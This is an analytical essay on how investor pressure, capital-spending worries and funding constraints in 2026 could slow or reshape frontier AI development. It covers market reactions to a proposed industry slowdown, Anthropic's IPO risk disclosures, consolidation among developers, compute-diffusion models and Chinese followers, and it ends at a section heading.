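On Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to make their models more capable at a slower pace. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Amodei said he was not asking for a halt to training (Asianet Newsable, *Chip Stocks Slide After Anthropic Calls For AI Industry Slowdown*), but AI and chip shares still fell when markets opened on Monday.

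| Share or index | Fall on 14 September 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 3% | Los Angeles Times |
| AMD | 4% | Los Angeles Times |
| Intel | 6% | Los Angeles Times |
| SoftBank, an OpenAI shareholder | 11% | Los Angeles Times |
| Samsung Electronics | 3.8% | Asianet Newsable |
| SK Hynix | More than 5% | Asianet Newsable |
| KOSPI, South Korea's main index | 3.6% | Asianet Newsable |

Chip stocks fell 5.9% in a single session, according to Scott's *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call* (2026). The Philadelphia semiconductor index was still up nearly 60% for the year after Monday's selling, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026). If the 5.9% figure refers to that index, the index lost about a seventh of what it had gained in 2026.

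These falls are consistent with the view that investors dislike slower progress, but they are not a clean test of it. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose leaders had proposed a slowdown, were not publicly listed, so the stock market could not directly price its effect on them. Chipmakers lose sales if developers buy less computing, whether or not models keep improving. SoftBank's shareholders had also learned that OpenAI would not list that year. Investors were already worried about higher interest rates and rising oil prices.

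The falls also depended on how seriously investors took the proposal. If they had put the chance of a real slowdown at 20%, a 5% fall would imply a 25% fall if a slowdown were certain. Invesco doubted that the developers were serious and thought any pause might last only weeks. It noted that Anthropic had not changed its investment plans, and said it would worry about the AI boom only if demand for computing began to grow more slowly. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, suspected the warnings were hype to hide slowing growth, according to 李 in *AI开发放缓=资本开支见顶？*. Anyone who sold for that reason was worried about customer demand rather than safety.

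The fund managers who spoke to Reuters disagreed about how much a slowdown would matter:

- Chuck Carlson of Horizon Investment Services wanted to see cancelled orders or data centres before he treated the slowdown as more than talk. He also expected shareholders to demand continued growth from OpenAI and Anthropic once they had listed.
- Erik Kratz of Arena Private Wealth thought chipmakers had fallen further than hyperscalers because slower capability gains would hurt them most. But he argued that "a credible safety framework makes the long-duration capex easier to underwrite", and he worried more about excessive regulation than about slower development.
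- James Humphries of Mindset Wealth Management said that the prices of chip and infrastructure shares assumed an uninterrupted boom and left almost no room for an industry-imposed speed limit.
- Michael Bruun of Goldman Sachs Alternatives listed regulation, geopolitical tension and new technical approaches as uncertainties, but still saw opportunities to invest in AI.

Kratz's argument is more about safeguards than speed. Investors in a data centre need it to earn money for years, and an accident that led governments to restrict AI could leave it without enough customers. If independent evaluations make such an accident less likely, investors might accept a lower return and developers could build more. Safety measures would then help finance the expansion that some supporters of a slowdown want to prevent.

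In *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026), Billy Leung of Global X Management said slower capability gains would help companies make money from what they had already built, as long as adoption kept growing. Charu Chanana of Saxo Markets noted that technology valuations are based on a relentless pace of model development. None of these investors proposed a halt, but Leung and Chanana may both be right about a slowdown. It could improve a company's cash flow and still lower its share price, because buyers had paid for faster growth.

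### What Anthropic told investors about delays

Six weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic had to explain to prospective shareholders what caution might cost them. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company's prospectus contains about 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Yeni Şafak quotes a warning that Anthropic's models might improve more slowly than those of rivals who take fewer precautions. Anthropic also said it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release and might get this wrong, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

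A delay would be expensive because many of Anthropic's costs are fixed, while its revenue depends on how much customers use its models. The company warned that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. It could pay for a two-month delay from its reserves, but it owes about $5.8 billion a month in near-term computing commitments whether or not it has a new model to sell. That is slightly more than its average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

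Anthropic also gave investors financial reasons not to hurry. It warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to add adequate safeguards, which could lead to accidents and regulation that would hurt its business. If it found a dangerous capability after release, it might have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. A shareholder who takes these warnings seriously should want enough testing to avoid a costly failure. That may be much less than the public would want, since the company would not bear all the damage.

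These warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic would do. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and they can warn about a delay without intending one. thezvi thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In thezvi's reading, its business plan depends on "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems would do the work of improving AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

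Shareholders would have limited grounds to complain about a delay. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its mission against shareholder returns, as PitchBook (2026) notes. That gives its directors some room to hold back a profitable model. Investors bought shares in the listing knowing about this duty and the company's warnings that it may slow down for safety, so a company can evidently still raise money after giving such warnings. However, investors may have doubted that Anthropic would slow down by much.

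### What fund managers wanted in November

By November, investors' main complaint was about spending. Bank of America surveyed fund managers between 6 and 12 November 2026, during a fall in technology shares. Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020, according to PYMNTS. A record net 38% thought companies were investing too much. According to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*, 52% expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, up from 30% in October.

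According to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*, the bank's strategist Michael Hartnett took this as a "big" message that companies should pause AI spending. But the 52% were predicting a cut, which some of them may have thought was a bad idea, and the 16% and 38% appear to refer to capital spending by companies in general. None of these questions was about whether AI models should improve more slowly.

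More of the managers still held an unusually large position in technology shares than an unusually small one, but the gap had shrunk from 37 percentage points to 12 in a month, the steepest monthly fall since June 2006. Globes suggests that they doubted the price of these shares and the scale of investment more than the technology itself. The two tail risks they named most often were an AI bubble (34%) and a credit crisis at a hyperscaler (31%). Investors could lose money on AI in either case, even if the models work.

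The companies that buy AI seemed more committed. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies. None planned to cut their AI budgets, and 73% of the companies expected to raise them. The survey ran between May and July, before the autumn fall in share prices, so some executives may have changed their minds.

### Why investors dislike both heavy spending and slow progress

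This is partly because investors own different companies. Hyperscalers' capex is revenue for Nvidia and other suppliers, so a cut that pleases Amazon's shareholders may hurt Nvidia's shareholders. September's sharpest falls were mostly in suppliers' shares, while the question to managers in the November survey was about corporate spending more broadly. A fund that owns both kinds of company may want Amazon to spend less and still sell its Nvidia shares when Amazon does so.

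The two complaints can also come from a single shareholder, because heavy spending raises a company's costs and slower progress lowers the revenue it can expect. Either one reduces profit. Take a company that is considering three uses of its money, with invented figures for what each would cost and earn over its lifetime:

| Plan | Cost | Change in revenue | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the next frontier model | $10 billion | +$25 billion | +$15 billion |
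| Build a data centre before finding customers for it | $15 billion | +$5 billion | −$10 billion |
| Delay the new model two months for safety tests | $1 billion | −$4 billion | −$5 billion |

An investor interested only in returns would keep the model and drop the data centre, which would cut the total cost from $26 billion to $11 billion without making the model any worse. The same investor would also drop the safety delay, unless it prevented an expected loss of more than $5 billion. Investors can therefore demand a very large cut in spending and still oppose even a short delay to the next model.

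In practice, outside investors see total capex, revenue and cash flow but can rarely see what each project earns, and managers decide what to cut. A manager who needs better results next quarter may cut research because its benefits arrive later and are hard to prove. The data centre in the table might also have been used to train the model after next, so dropping it could slow progress a couple of years later.

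The third step of the argument therefore holds best for moderate cuts. AI companies spend a lot on computing that does not go to frontier research, and investors who care about returns would want them to cut the least productive part of that spending first. But if OpenAI could not pay for much of the computing it has reportedly reserved, cutting poor projects might not save enough to avoid reducing research that its investors would want to keep.

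## The case that tighter funding changes who leads

If OpenAI had to cut its research for lack of money, its rivals might continue theirs, hire some of its researchers and rent the chips it could no longer afford. The best available model would then keep improving, though a different company might train it. On this view, scarce money removes weaker developers and hardly slows those better protected from investor pressure. Whether that happens depends on how unevenly investors press developers to limit spending, and on how many of the others' researchers and chips the survivors can take over.

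### Which developers need investors most

Developers that rely on new funding rounds or debt are the most exposed to tighter funding, and OpenAI is the largest of them. In October 2026, Elon Musk agreed with investor Chamath Palihapitiya that debt markets had largely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* (2026). Musk said SpaceX could borrow $40 billion for chips because of its investment-grade status and its income from rockets and Starlink, its satellite internet service. He competes with the companies he was describing, and it is unclear whether lenders had agreed on the final price of SpaceX's debt. But if he is right, lenders are still funding AI but favour developers that belong to larger businesses.

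Those larger businesses are under more strain than they were a year ago. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together had free cash flow of $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and about minus $45 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua. Meta's was minus $2.1 billion, its first negative quarter since it listed in 2012, and Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion.

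Alphabet and Meta can still raise money on a scale that few developers could match. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities, enough to cover more than two years of shortfalls at the third-quarter rate. Meta plans to sell $95 billion with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. That would cover more than eleven years of shortfalls at Meta's third-quarter rate, so the company presumably expects to spend much more.

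Some companies have further protection because their founders control the votes. Under a dual-class share structure, the founders' shares carry more votes than the shares the public can buy. At Meta and Alphabet, each Class B share has ten votes and each Class A share has one. Meta (2026) reported that about 1.76 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares were represented at its annual meeting in May 2026. The Class B shares were about 16% of the shares represented but had about 66% of the votes.

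Mark Zuckerberg controls more than 61% of Meta's voting power, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, which sets out a shareholder proposal to end the company's unequal voting rights. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control 52% of Alphabet's votes while owning less than 11% of the company, according to a similar proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*.

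A large majority of Meta's other shareholders can object without effect. *Meta AGM Results*, from the newsletter corpgov, reports 85.2% support for the 2026 proposal on Meta's dual-class structure, but that count appears to exclude Zuckerberg's votes. If every Class B share opposed the proposal, 85.2% of the Class A votes would be only about 29% of all votes.

Zuckerberg's voting control lets him ignore shareholders who want Meta to spend less, but he can't make anyone buy its new securities. His control therefore protected Meta's AI spending better when the company could pay for it from its own cash flow. Microsoft, by contrast, has the strongest cash flow of the four largest hyperscalers but no founder who could outvote the other shareholders.

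Governments also fund some developers. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in Anthropic. A state fund may accept a low return in exchange for data centres in its own country or early access to chips and models, so it may stay when private investors leave. But Gulf governments have other uses for their money, particularly when oil prices fall.

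### How consolidation happens

The simplest way tighter funding could change who leads is by causing a leading developer to fail. Builder.ai, a British company that sold software for making apps with AI, began insolvency proceedings in May 2025 after a lender seized most of its cash. Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign fund had invested in it, so rich backers do not guarantee a rescue. However, Builder.ai did not train frontier models, and none of the leading American developers has failed in this way.

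A weak developer can also keep competing by merging with a company that has steadier income. Musk combined xAI with his social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX took over the combined company in February 2026. xAI had few business customers and had gone through several rounds of job cuts and restructuring, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). After the takeover, xAI could draw on Starlink's revenue and, from June, on the money SpaceX raised by listing its shares. The number of frontier developers didn't fall, because SpaceX had not been one.

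SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI assistant for programmers, removed an independent company that was doing well. Cursor had about $2.6 billion in annualised revenue when it agreed to sell, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Acquires AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Bn* (2026), and the $60 billion price was about twice its November 2025 valuation. Cursor said it sold to get more computing power, and told customers that SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that were also cheaper to run, Bloomberg reports. A growing developer can therefore give up its independence if it can't get enough chips by itself.

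SpaceX paid for Cursor with 389.29 million new shares, according to Europa Press' *SpaceX formaliza la adquisición de Cursor por 52.000 millones* (2026). That valued each share at about $154. At the November 2026 price of about $141, the purchase would have taken 9% more shares. So when investors mark down one company's shares more than another's, they change which of the two can afford to buy smaller developers.

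A company can also hire a team without buying the business. In July 2025, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a competitor of Cursor, and hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company a few days later. The month before, Meta paid over $14 billion for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive to lead Meta's AI work. Such deals can be quicker than a takeover because regulators often have to approve acquisitions but not hiring.

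In each of these cases, people or technology moved to another company and stayed in use. Suppose two developers have 100 and 60 units of research compute, and the smaller one fails and the larger one takes over all its chips. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimates, 60% more training compute with unchanged methods would make the larger developer's time horizon about 24% longer. If horizons double every four months, the best model would arrive about five weeks earlier, a one-time gain, even though the industry had no more chips than before.

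The gain could be smaller than this, because the surviving company has to pay for the extra chips and the industry loses whatever the other team would have discovered on its own. A leader with fewer rivals also risks losing fewer customers when it delays a model, so it has less reason to hurry.

Consolidation also requires a company that can still afford to buy others. If OpenAI failed, investors might decide that they had overestimated what frontier AI can earn and withdraw from its rivals too. They would have reason to do so if customers had stopped paying for AI, but if OpenAI's customers had moved to Anthropic and Google, those companies would look like better investments than before.

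### A challenger that spends more

SpaceX plans to spend far more on AI at a time when investors are pressing other companies to spend less. Finance.ua reports that the company expects to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, with the 2027 money going to its Colossus data centres in Tennessee. Amazon spent $75.8 billion in the third quarter, and a full year at that rate would come to slightly more than SpaceX's 2027 figure.

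The 2026 figure is consistent with other accounts. SpaceX spent roughly $48 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to ABC Money's *SpaceX confirms $74bn data centre investment in Texas, Arizona* (2026), and has told investors to expect another $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter.

The $278 billion is harder to confirm. On its October investor call, SpaceX set a target of at least 13 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2027, up from 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September 2026. (Companies measure large data centres by the power they draw.) In the independent newsletter piece *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors had to calculate the cost of that target itself, and estimated $225 billion to about $362 billion for 2027. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026) puts the cost of one gigawatt at $30 billion to $50 billion, or $300 billion to $500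 billion for the 10 gigawatts planned for 2027. S&P Global's estimate of SpaceX's total 2027 capex was lower, at nearly $200 billion, according to Kiplinger's *SpaceX’s Vision of the Future Requires Sky-High Spending* (2026), but it dates from September, before SpaceX raised its target. So $278 billion is a plausible price for what SpaceX says it will build, but the company has not confirmed it as guidance.

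SpaceX can't pay for this capital spending alone. It had net cash of $51.0 billion at the end of September, after a free cash outflow of $10.0 billion in the third quarter, according to Hargreaves Lansdown. Capital spending will rise by another $15 billion to $20 billion in the fourth quarter. If cash from operations stayed the same, the outflow would reach $25 billion to $30 billion a quarter and use up SpaceX's net cash in about two quarters. Hargreaves Lansdown also expects SpaceX to need more money within six months, though on an optimistic view it could fund itself by 2028.

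SpaceX therefore depends on investors as much as many of the companies they are pressing to control costs, but for now they are willing to fund it. Its shares rose 8.1% in after-hours trading following its third-quarter results, while Alphabet's fell 13% after its own. One likely reason is that SpaceX's AI revenue had grown more than ninefold in a year to $7.6 billion (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). If sales stop keeping pace with spending, investors could turn against SpaceX too.

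Money may not be the only limit. According to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google's 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months* (2026), SemiAnalysis considers the 13-gigawatt target achievable, though it had identified sites for only a little over 9 gigawatts, of which 3.6 were under construction. In November, SpaceX announced another $74 billion of spending on two campuses. The Texas campus, at about $24 billion, is meant to train frontier models. The Arizona campus, at about $50 billion, still needs approval from local electricity cooperatives, ABC Money reports.

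Even if SpaceX builds everything it has planned, its own models may not take the lead. Its Grok models have so far been less successful than those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and most of its AI revenue comes from renting computing capacity to other developers, including Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, according to Sriram. In August, SemiAnalysis assumed that SpaceX would rent out half of its additional capacity. In that case, much of the money investors give SpaceX will help its rivals train better models.

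But SpaceX can also take back some of this capacity, because it can end its contract with Anthropic from early 2027. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to use more than 220,000 of SpaceX's chips. If SpaceX moved them to Grok, it would strengthen its own research and weaken a leading rival's without building anything, though it would lose the rent that makes its spending acceptable to investors.

### Cheaper training helps followers and leaders

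A squeeze that favours rich companies makes it harder for others to stay near the frontier, but falling training costs make it easier. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, examine how these costs affect the gap between developers. They write a model's performance as a function of the money spent on training compute:

p = f(i)

Here p is performance and i is investment. The function f combines algorithmic efficiency with the amount of computing a dollar buys, and it rises over time as methods and chips improve. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

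When f rises, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it and followers can get to where the leader was. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys higher performance, which moves the leader further ahead. They call this the performance effect.

Suppose a dollar spent on training buys three times as much effective compute each year, and three developers keep their budgets constant. The table shows how much each budget is worth in today's dollars.

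| Training budget | Today | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | $81 billion |
| $100 million | $100 million | $900 million | $8.1 billion |
| $10 million | $10 million | $90 million | $810 million |

If a capability costs $800 million to train today, only the largest developer has it now. The middle one can reach it within two years and the smallest within four. After four years, the largest developer can train a model that would cost $81 billion today, and it still has ten times the effective compute of the middle one.

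The delay between a leader and a follower depends on the ratio of their budgets:

delay in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly gain)

Suppose the leader's budget is 10 times the follower's and the cost of training a given model falls to a third each year. The follower then matches the leader's model after about 25 months. If investors halve only the leader's budget, the delay falls to about 18 months. If they halve only the follower's, it rises to about 33 months. If they halve both, it stays at about 25 months, although each developer trains a weaker model than it otherwise would. In this example, the follower can't overtake the leader through cheaper training alone and needs either a larger budget than the leader or a better way of using its money.

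Pilz and colleagues also discuss why the real gap may widen over time. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. In the example, if the leader doubled its budget every year and the middle developer did not, the ratio would reach 40 after two years, and the delay would grow to about 40 months. Investors who stopped this growth would keep followers closer to the frontier. Leaders also tend to find better methods first and increasingly keep them secret. Google, Amazon and Meta design some of their own chips, which probably gives them cheaper computing than developers who rent.

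Followers can also catch up once a model does a task about as well as anyone needs, because further improvement then earns its developer little. Handwritten-digit recognition reached this point in the early 2000s. The leader's model may remain technically better at such tasks, but the difference matters little in practice. The leader may still keep its customers by building the model into products they already use. In fields such as trading or litigation, however, even a small advantage can be worth a lot, because customers pay to beat an opponent.

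### Chinese developers

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, who get much of their money from outside the American market. DeepSeek was an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. Alibaba can finance its Qwen models from online shopping and cloud services, much as Google finances Gemini from advertising. Z.ai has raised money from funds run by Chinese city governments. A fall in American technology shares would not directly take money from any of these backers, though it could make investors elsewhere more cautious, as it did in South Korea in September.

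Some Chinese developers do answer to stock-market investors. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and each raised less than $1 billion, compared with the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised in November. Their smaller budgets leave them less to cut. But American export controls also limit which chips they can buy, so extra money would not necessarily buy them the computing power they want.

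Despite these constraints, they are not far behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the lag on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months. Both estimates cover only models that testers could use. A leader may have better models that it has not released, and a developer that trains with particular benchmarks in mind can look closer to the frontier than it is.

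With a yearly gain of 3, the delay formula implies that a lag of four to seven months corresponds to a leader with only 1.4 to 1.9 times the follower's training budget. If the follower's budget is also growing 2.5-fold a year, the ratio is 2 to 3.2. The fundraising gap is much larger, so Chinese developers must be making up for smaller budgets, whether by using their chips more efficiently or by learning from the leaders.

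### Would followers slow down with the leader?

If Chinese developers stay close mainly by learning from the leaders, a slower leader would slow them too. They can learn from published papers, from researchers who change jobs, or through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Seeing what a leading model can do also helps followers judge which ideas are worth pursuing and skip many of the experiments that failed.

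Suppose funding problems halve the leader's rate of progress. How soon a follower catches up then depends on how fast that follower can advance through its own work.

| Follower's own pace, compared with the leader's old pace | Catches up from 4 months behind | Catches up from 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| The same | After 8 months | After 14 months |
| Three-quarters | After 16 months | After 28 months |
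| Half or less | Never | Never |

A follower that can advance at the old pace on its own would restore the frontier's old rate of progress within about a year. A follower that advances at three-quarters of that pace would take longer to catch up, and the frontier would then still move more slowly than before. A follower that advances at only half that pace would never pass the leader, so the leader's slowdown would last.

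Chinese developers probably depend only partly on the leaders' work. They also do original research. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model described a way of training models to reason that developers elsewhere then used. Pilz and colleagues list independent discovery as one of the few ways leaders' secret methods still reach others. But experiments already take up most of the research compute at some leading developers, and a follower with nobody to copy would have to run more of them. With fewer chips, it would struggle to keep up its old pace.

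Followers depend on leaders, but a shortage of money at the frontier would slow followers substantially only if it affected most of the leaders at once. If OpenAI alone ran short, Chinese developers could distil Claude or Gemini and read Google's papers instead. A shortage across most of the leaders is unlikely as long as some of them can pay from their own reserves or, like SpaceX, still find willing investors.

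## What companies cut when investors object to spending

Whether cost discipline slows AI depends largely on what managers cut when investors complain. Three episodes offer some evidence: a revolt by Meta's shareholders in 2022, the fall in chip shares in January 2025 after DeepSeek released a model that seemed unusually cheap to train, and the sell-off in autumn 2026. Spending on AI rose quickly after the first two. In the third, Alphabet and Meta had so far planned to raise more money, and Alphabet expected to spend more in 2027.

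### Meta, 2022 to 2024

In October 2022, Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter Capital published an open letter urging Meta to spend less. Meta's shares had fallen more than 60% since January, and it had recently reported its first drop in revenue since listing (Botros, *Less metaverse and more layoffs*, 2022). Gerstner thought Meta had too many employees and was spending far too much on the metaverse, Mark Zuckerberg's project to build virtual worlds.

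The activist investor wanted Meta's increase in AI investment to continue. The Deep Dive's *Activist Investor To Meta* (2022) quotes his view that it "was clearly well timed". He expected his proposals to double Meta's free cash flow to $40 billion a year, with half of the gain coming from cuts to staff costs and a quarter each from cuts to capex and metaverse spending.

The table compares his requests with the annual results that Meta (2023) and Meta (2024) published.

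| Gerstner's request | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| Cut staff costs by at least 20% | Had 22% fewer employees at the end of 2023 than a year earlier |
| Cut capex by at least $5 billion a year, to $25 billion | Cut capex by $3.9 billion, to $28.1 billion in 2023 |
| Limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year | Lost $13.7 billion on virtual and augmented reality in 2022, and expected a bigger loss in 2024 than in 2023 |
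| Keep investing in AI | Redesigned its data centres to suit AI, and raised its 2024 capex forecast partly because of AI |

Meta's capex in 2023 was about $7.4 billion, or a fifth, below the middle of its earlier forecast of $34 billion to $37 billion. Meta said it lowered the forecast because it was building fewer data centres while it switched to a cheaper design that could handle both AI and other work. It also cancelled several data-centre projects and wrote off $1.3 billion. Some of those sites might have held AI chips, so the cut may have delayed part of Meta's AI computing. But the shortfall equals only five weeks of the company's capex in 2025.

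Lower capex also contributed little to the free cash flow investors wanted. Meta's free cash flow rose from $18.4 billion in 2022 to $43.0 billion in 2023, above Gerstner's target. The capex cut accounted for about a sixth of that increase, and the rest came from operations, helped by 16% revenue growth.

Meta could have afforded its original plan. It spent $27.9 billion buying back its own shares in 2022 and another $20.0 billion in 2023, so it could have kept the cancelled data centres by buying back fewer. Zuckerberg could also outvote the other shareholders. One reason he may still have cared about the share price is that Meta pays its employees partly in shares, at a cost of $12.0 billion in 2022. After a 60% fall in the share price, the company has to give employees two and a half times as many shares to pay them the same amount.

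Gerstner's letter was probably not the main cause of the cuts. Altimeter owned just 0.1% of Meta, according to Tech Newsday's *Altimeter wants Meta to cut spending and jobs* (2022), and Meta had already reduced its hiring plans and was reportedly considering layoffs. The letter is therefore better evidence of what investors wanted than of why Meta acted. Other shareholders seem to have agreed with Gerstner, since Meta's shares jumped in February 2023 after the company announced a $40 billion buyback and Zuckerberg promised to cut weak projects. Fortune (2023) attributed the jump more to the promise than to the buyback.

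Meta's capex then grew far above its level before the letter, reaching $72 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In July 2025, Meta signalled another large increase for 2026, but its shares rose 11.5% in after-hours trading because advertising revenue had grown strongly, Fortune (2025) reported. The shares fell sharply that October after a similar warning.

In April 2026, Meta told staff that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and leave 6,000 vacancies unfilled (Nusca, 2026). The following week it raised its 2026 capex forecast by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion, and its shares fell about 5%, according to Newsmax's *Meta Lifts Capex Forecast, Doubles Down on AI* (2026). Meta was again cutting staff, but this time it was buying more computing. It even kept spending on virtual and augmented reality for years after the investor revolt, and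 in early 2026 it expected that division's losses to stay about level that year and shrink only afterwards.

Meta's response fits the view that investors redirect spending. Investors wanted Meta to save money but singled out AI as worth keeping, and most of the savings came from other parts of the business. Meta's response is weaker evidence that investors caused the later rise in AI spending. OpenAI released ChatGPT about a month after Gerstner's letter, and competition from it would have given Meta a reason to invest in AI whatever its shareholders thought.

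### After DeepSeek, 2025

Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value on 27 January 2025, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors feared that if DeepSeek could train a good model cheaply, AI companies would need fewer chips than expected. That would hurt chipmakers, but cheaper training could lower costs for the hyperscalers that buy the chips.

In February, news spread that Microsoft had dropped some data-centre leases in the United States. Analysts at TD Cowen thought it might have more capacity than it needed, according to Ferra.ru's *Microsoft сократил аренду дата-центров для ИИ в США*. Microsoft still planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that fiscal year.

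The Decoder's *Microsoft downshifts on data centers*, which relays research by SemiAnalysis, describes a bigger retreat with a different cause. The 2 gigawatts of leases that Microsoft cancelled were only non-binding letters of intent. Its freeze on 1.5 gigawatts of its own data centres, planned for 2025 and 2026, mattered more. Microsoft had stopped signing new leases in mid-2024, about half a year before chip shares fell, so DeepSeek cannot have triggered the retreat.

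SemiAnalysis attributed the freeze mainly to weaker-than-expected demand for Microsoft's own AI products and to OpenAI no longer relying exclusively on Microsoft for computing. OpenAI moved much of its training to Oracle and Crusoe, which were building a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Texas, and signed a five-year contract with CoreWeave worth $11.9 billion. The Texas site alone was four-fifths the size of what Microsoft had frozen. Anyone who looked only at Microsoft would have missed that its most important AI customer was expanding elsewhere.

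Microsoft's spending then rose too. Its $80 billion plan implied an average of $20 billion a quarter, but its capex reached $34.9 billion in the first quarter of the next fiscal year. That figure may include leases that the plan left out. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent $113 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and $207 billion a year later.

This episode is weak evidence of what happens when money runs short, because the hyperscalers could still pay for most of their investment from their own cash after share prices fell. Alphabet alone had free cash flow of $24.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

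### The sell-off in October 2026

A year later, Alphabet's free cash flow was negative. The four companies' combined capex had risen 83%, and they expected to spend another $232 billion in the fourth quarter, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). They lost about $900 billion of market value on Thursday 29 October, more than half of it at Alphabet. The loss of more than $1 trillion that Quiroz-Gutierrez reports came the next day and covers the whole Nasdaq 100.

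But investors weren't reacting only to higher spending. Alphabet's quarterly capex was $51.4 billion, below the $55.1 billion analysts had expected, and Microsoft had also spent less than expected. Alphabet disappointed investors mainly because its older business was bringing in less money to pay for AI. Growth in its search revenue had slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, partly because people were reading AI-generated answers instead of following links. Its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, while analysts had expected it to be close to zero, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

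Amazon's cloud business was growing strongly, but weak retail revenue meant that the company would need more debt to finance its data centres, Christopher Low of FHN Financial told AFP in comments carried by TechCentral.ie. So a hyperscaler can face pressure to spend less on AI even when its AI business is doing well.

That success also gave the companies a reason not to cut capex. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled over the year, to $30.7 billion, and Alphabet said customers wanted more data-centre capacity than it could supply. Cutting capex would have saved Alphabet cash at first but reduced its cloud sales later.

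Alphabet could instead have cut its large research budget. It reported an operating loss of $7.66 billion on activities it runs for the whole company, mainly because of AI research and development. Eliminating that loss would have covered more than four-fifths of the quarter's cash shortfall, if all of it was cash spending. But Alphabet announced a new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on the day of its results, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the company was again leading at the frontier. According to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, investors also worry about companies spending too little and falling behind.

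Alphabet and Meta planned to cover their shortfalls by selling securities. The table lists what several companies said about spending after 2026.

| Company | Capex forecast for 2026 | Later plans |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $195 billion to $205 billion, unchanged | A significant increase in 2027 |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion, down from $175 billion | Faster growth in the first half of 2027 |
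| Nebius (neocloud) | About $27 billion, up from $20 billion to $25 billion | $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027 |
| IREN (neocloud) | Not given for the calendar year | About $15 billion over the rest of its fiscal year |

None of these plans cuts spending in 2027. UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) puts Alphabet's 2027 capex above $300 billion, but the company's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said she would give more details only with its fourth-quarter results. Amazon also signalled in October that it would keep spending heavily. These statements do not cover Meta or Oracle, and the companies made them before AI shares fell further in November.

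### Why Microsoft lowered its forecast

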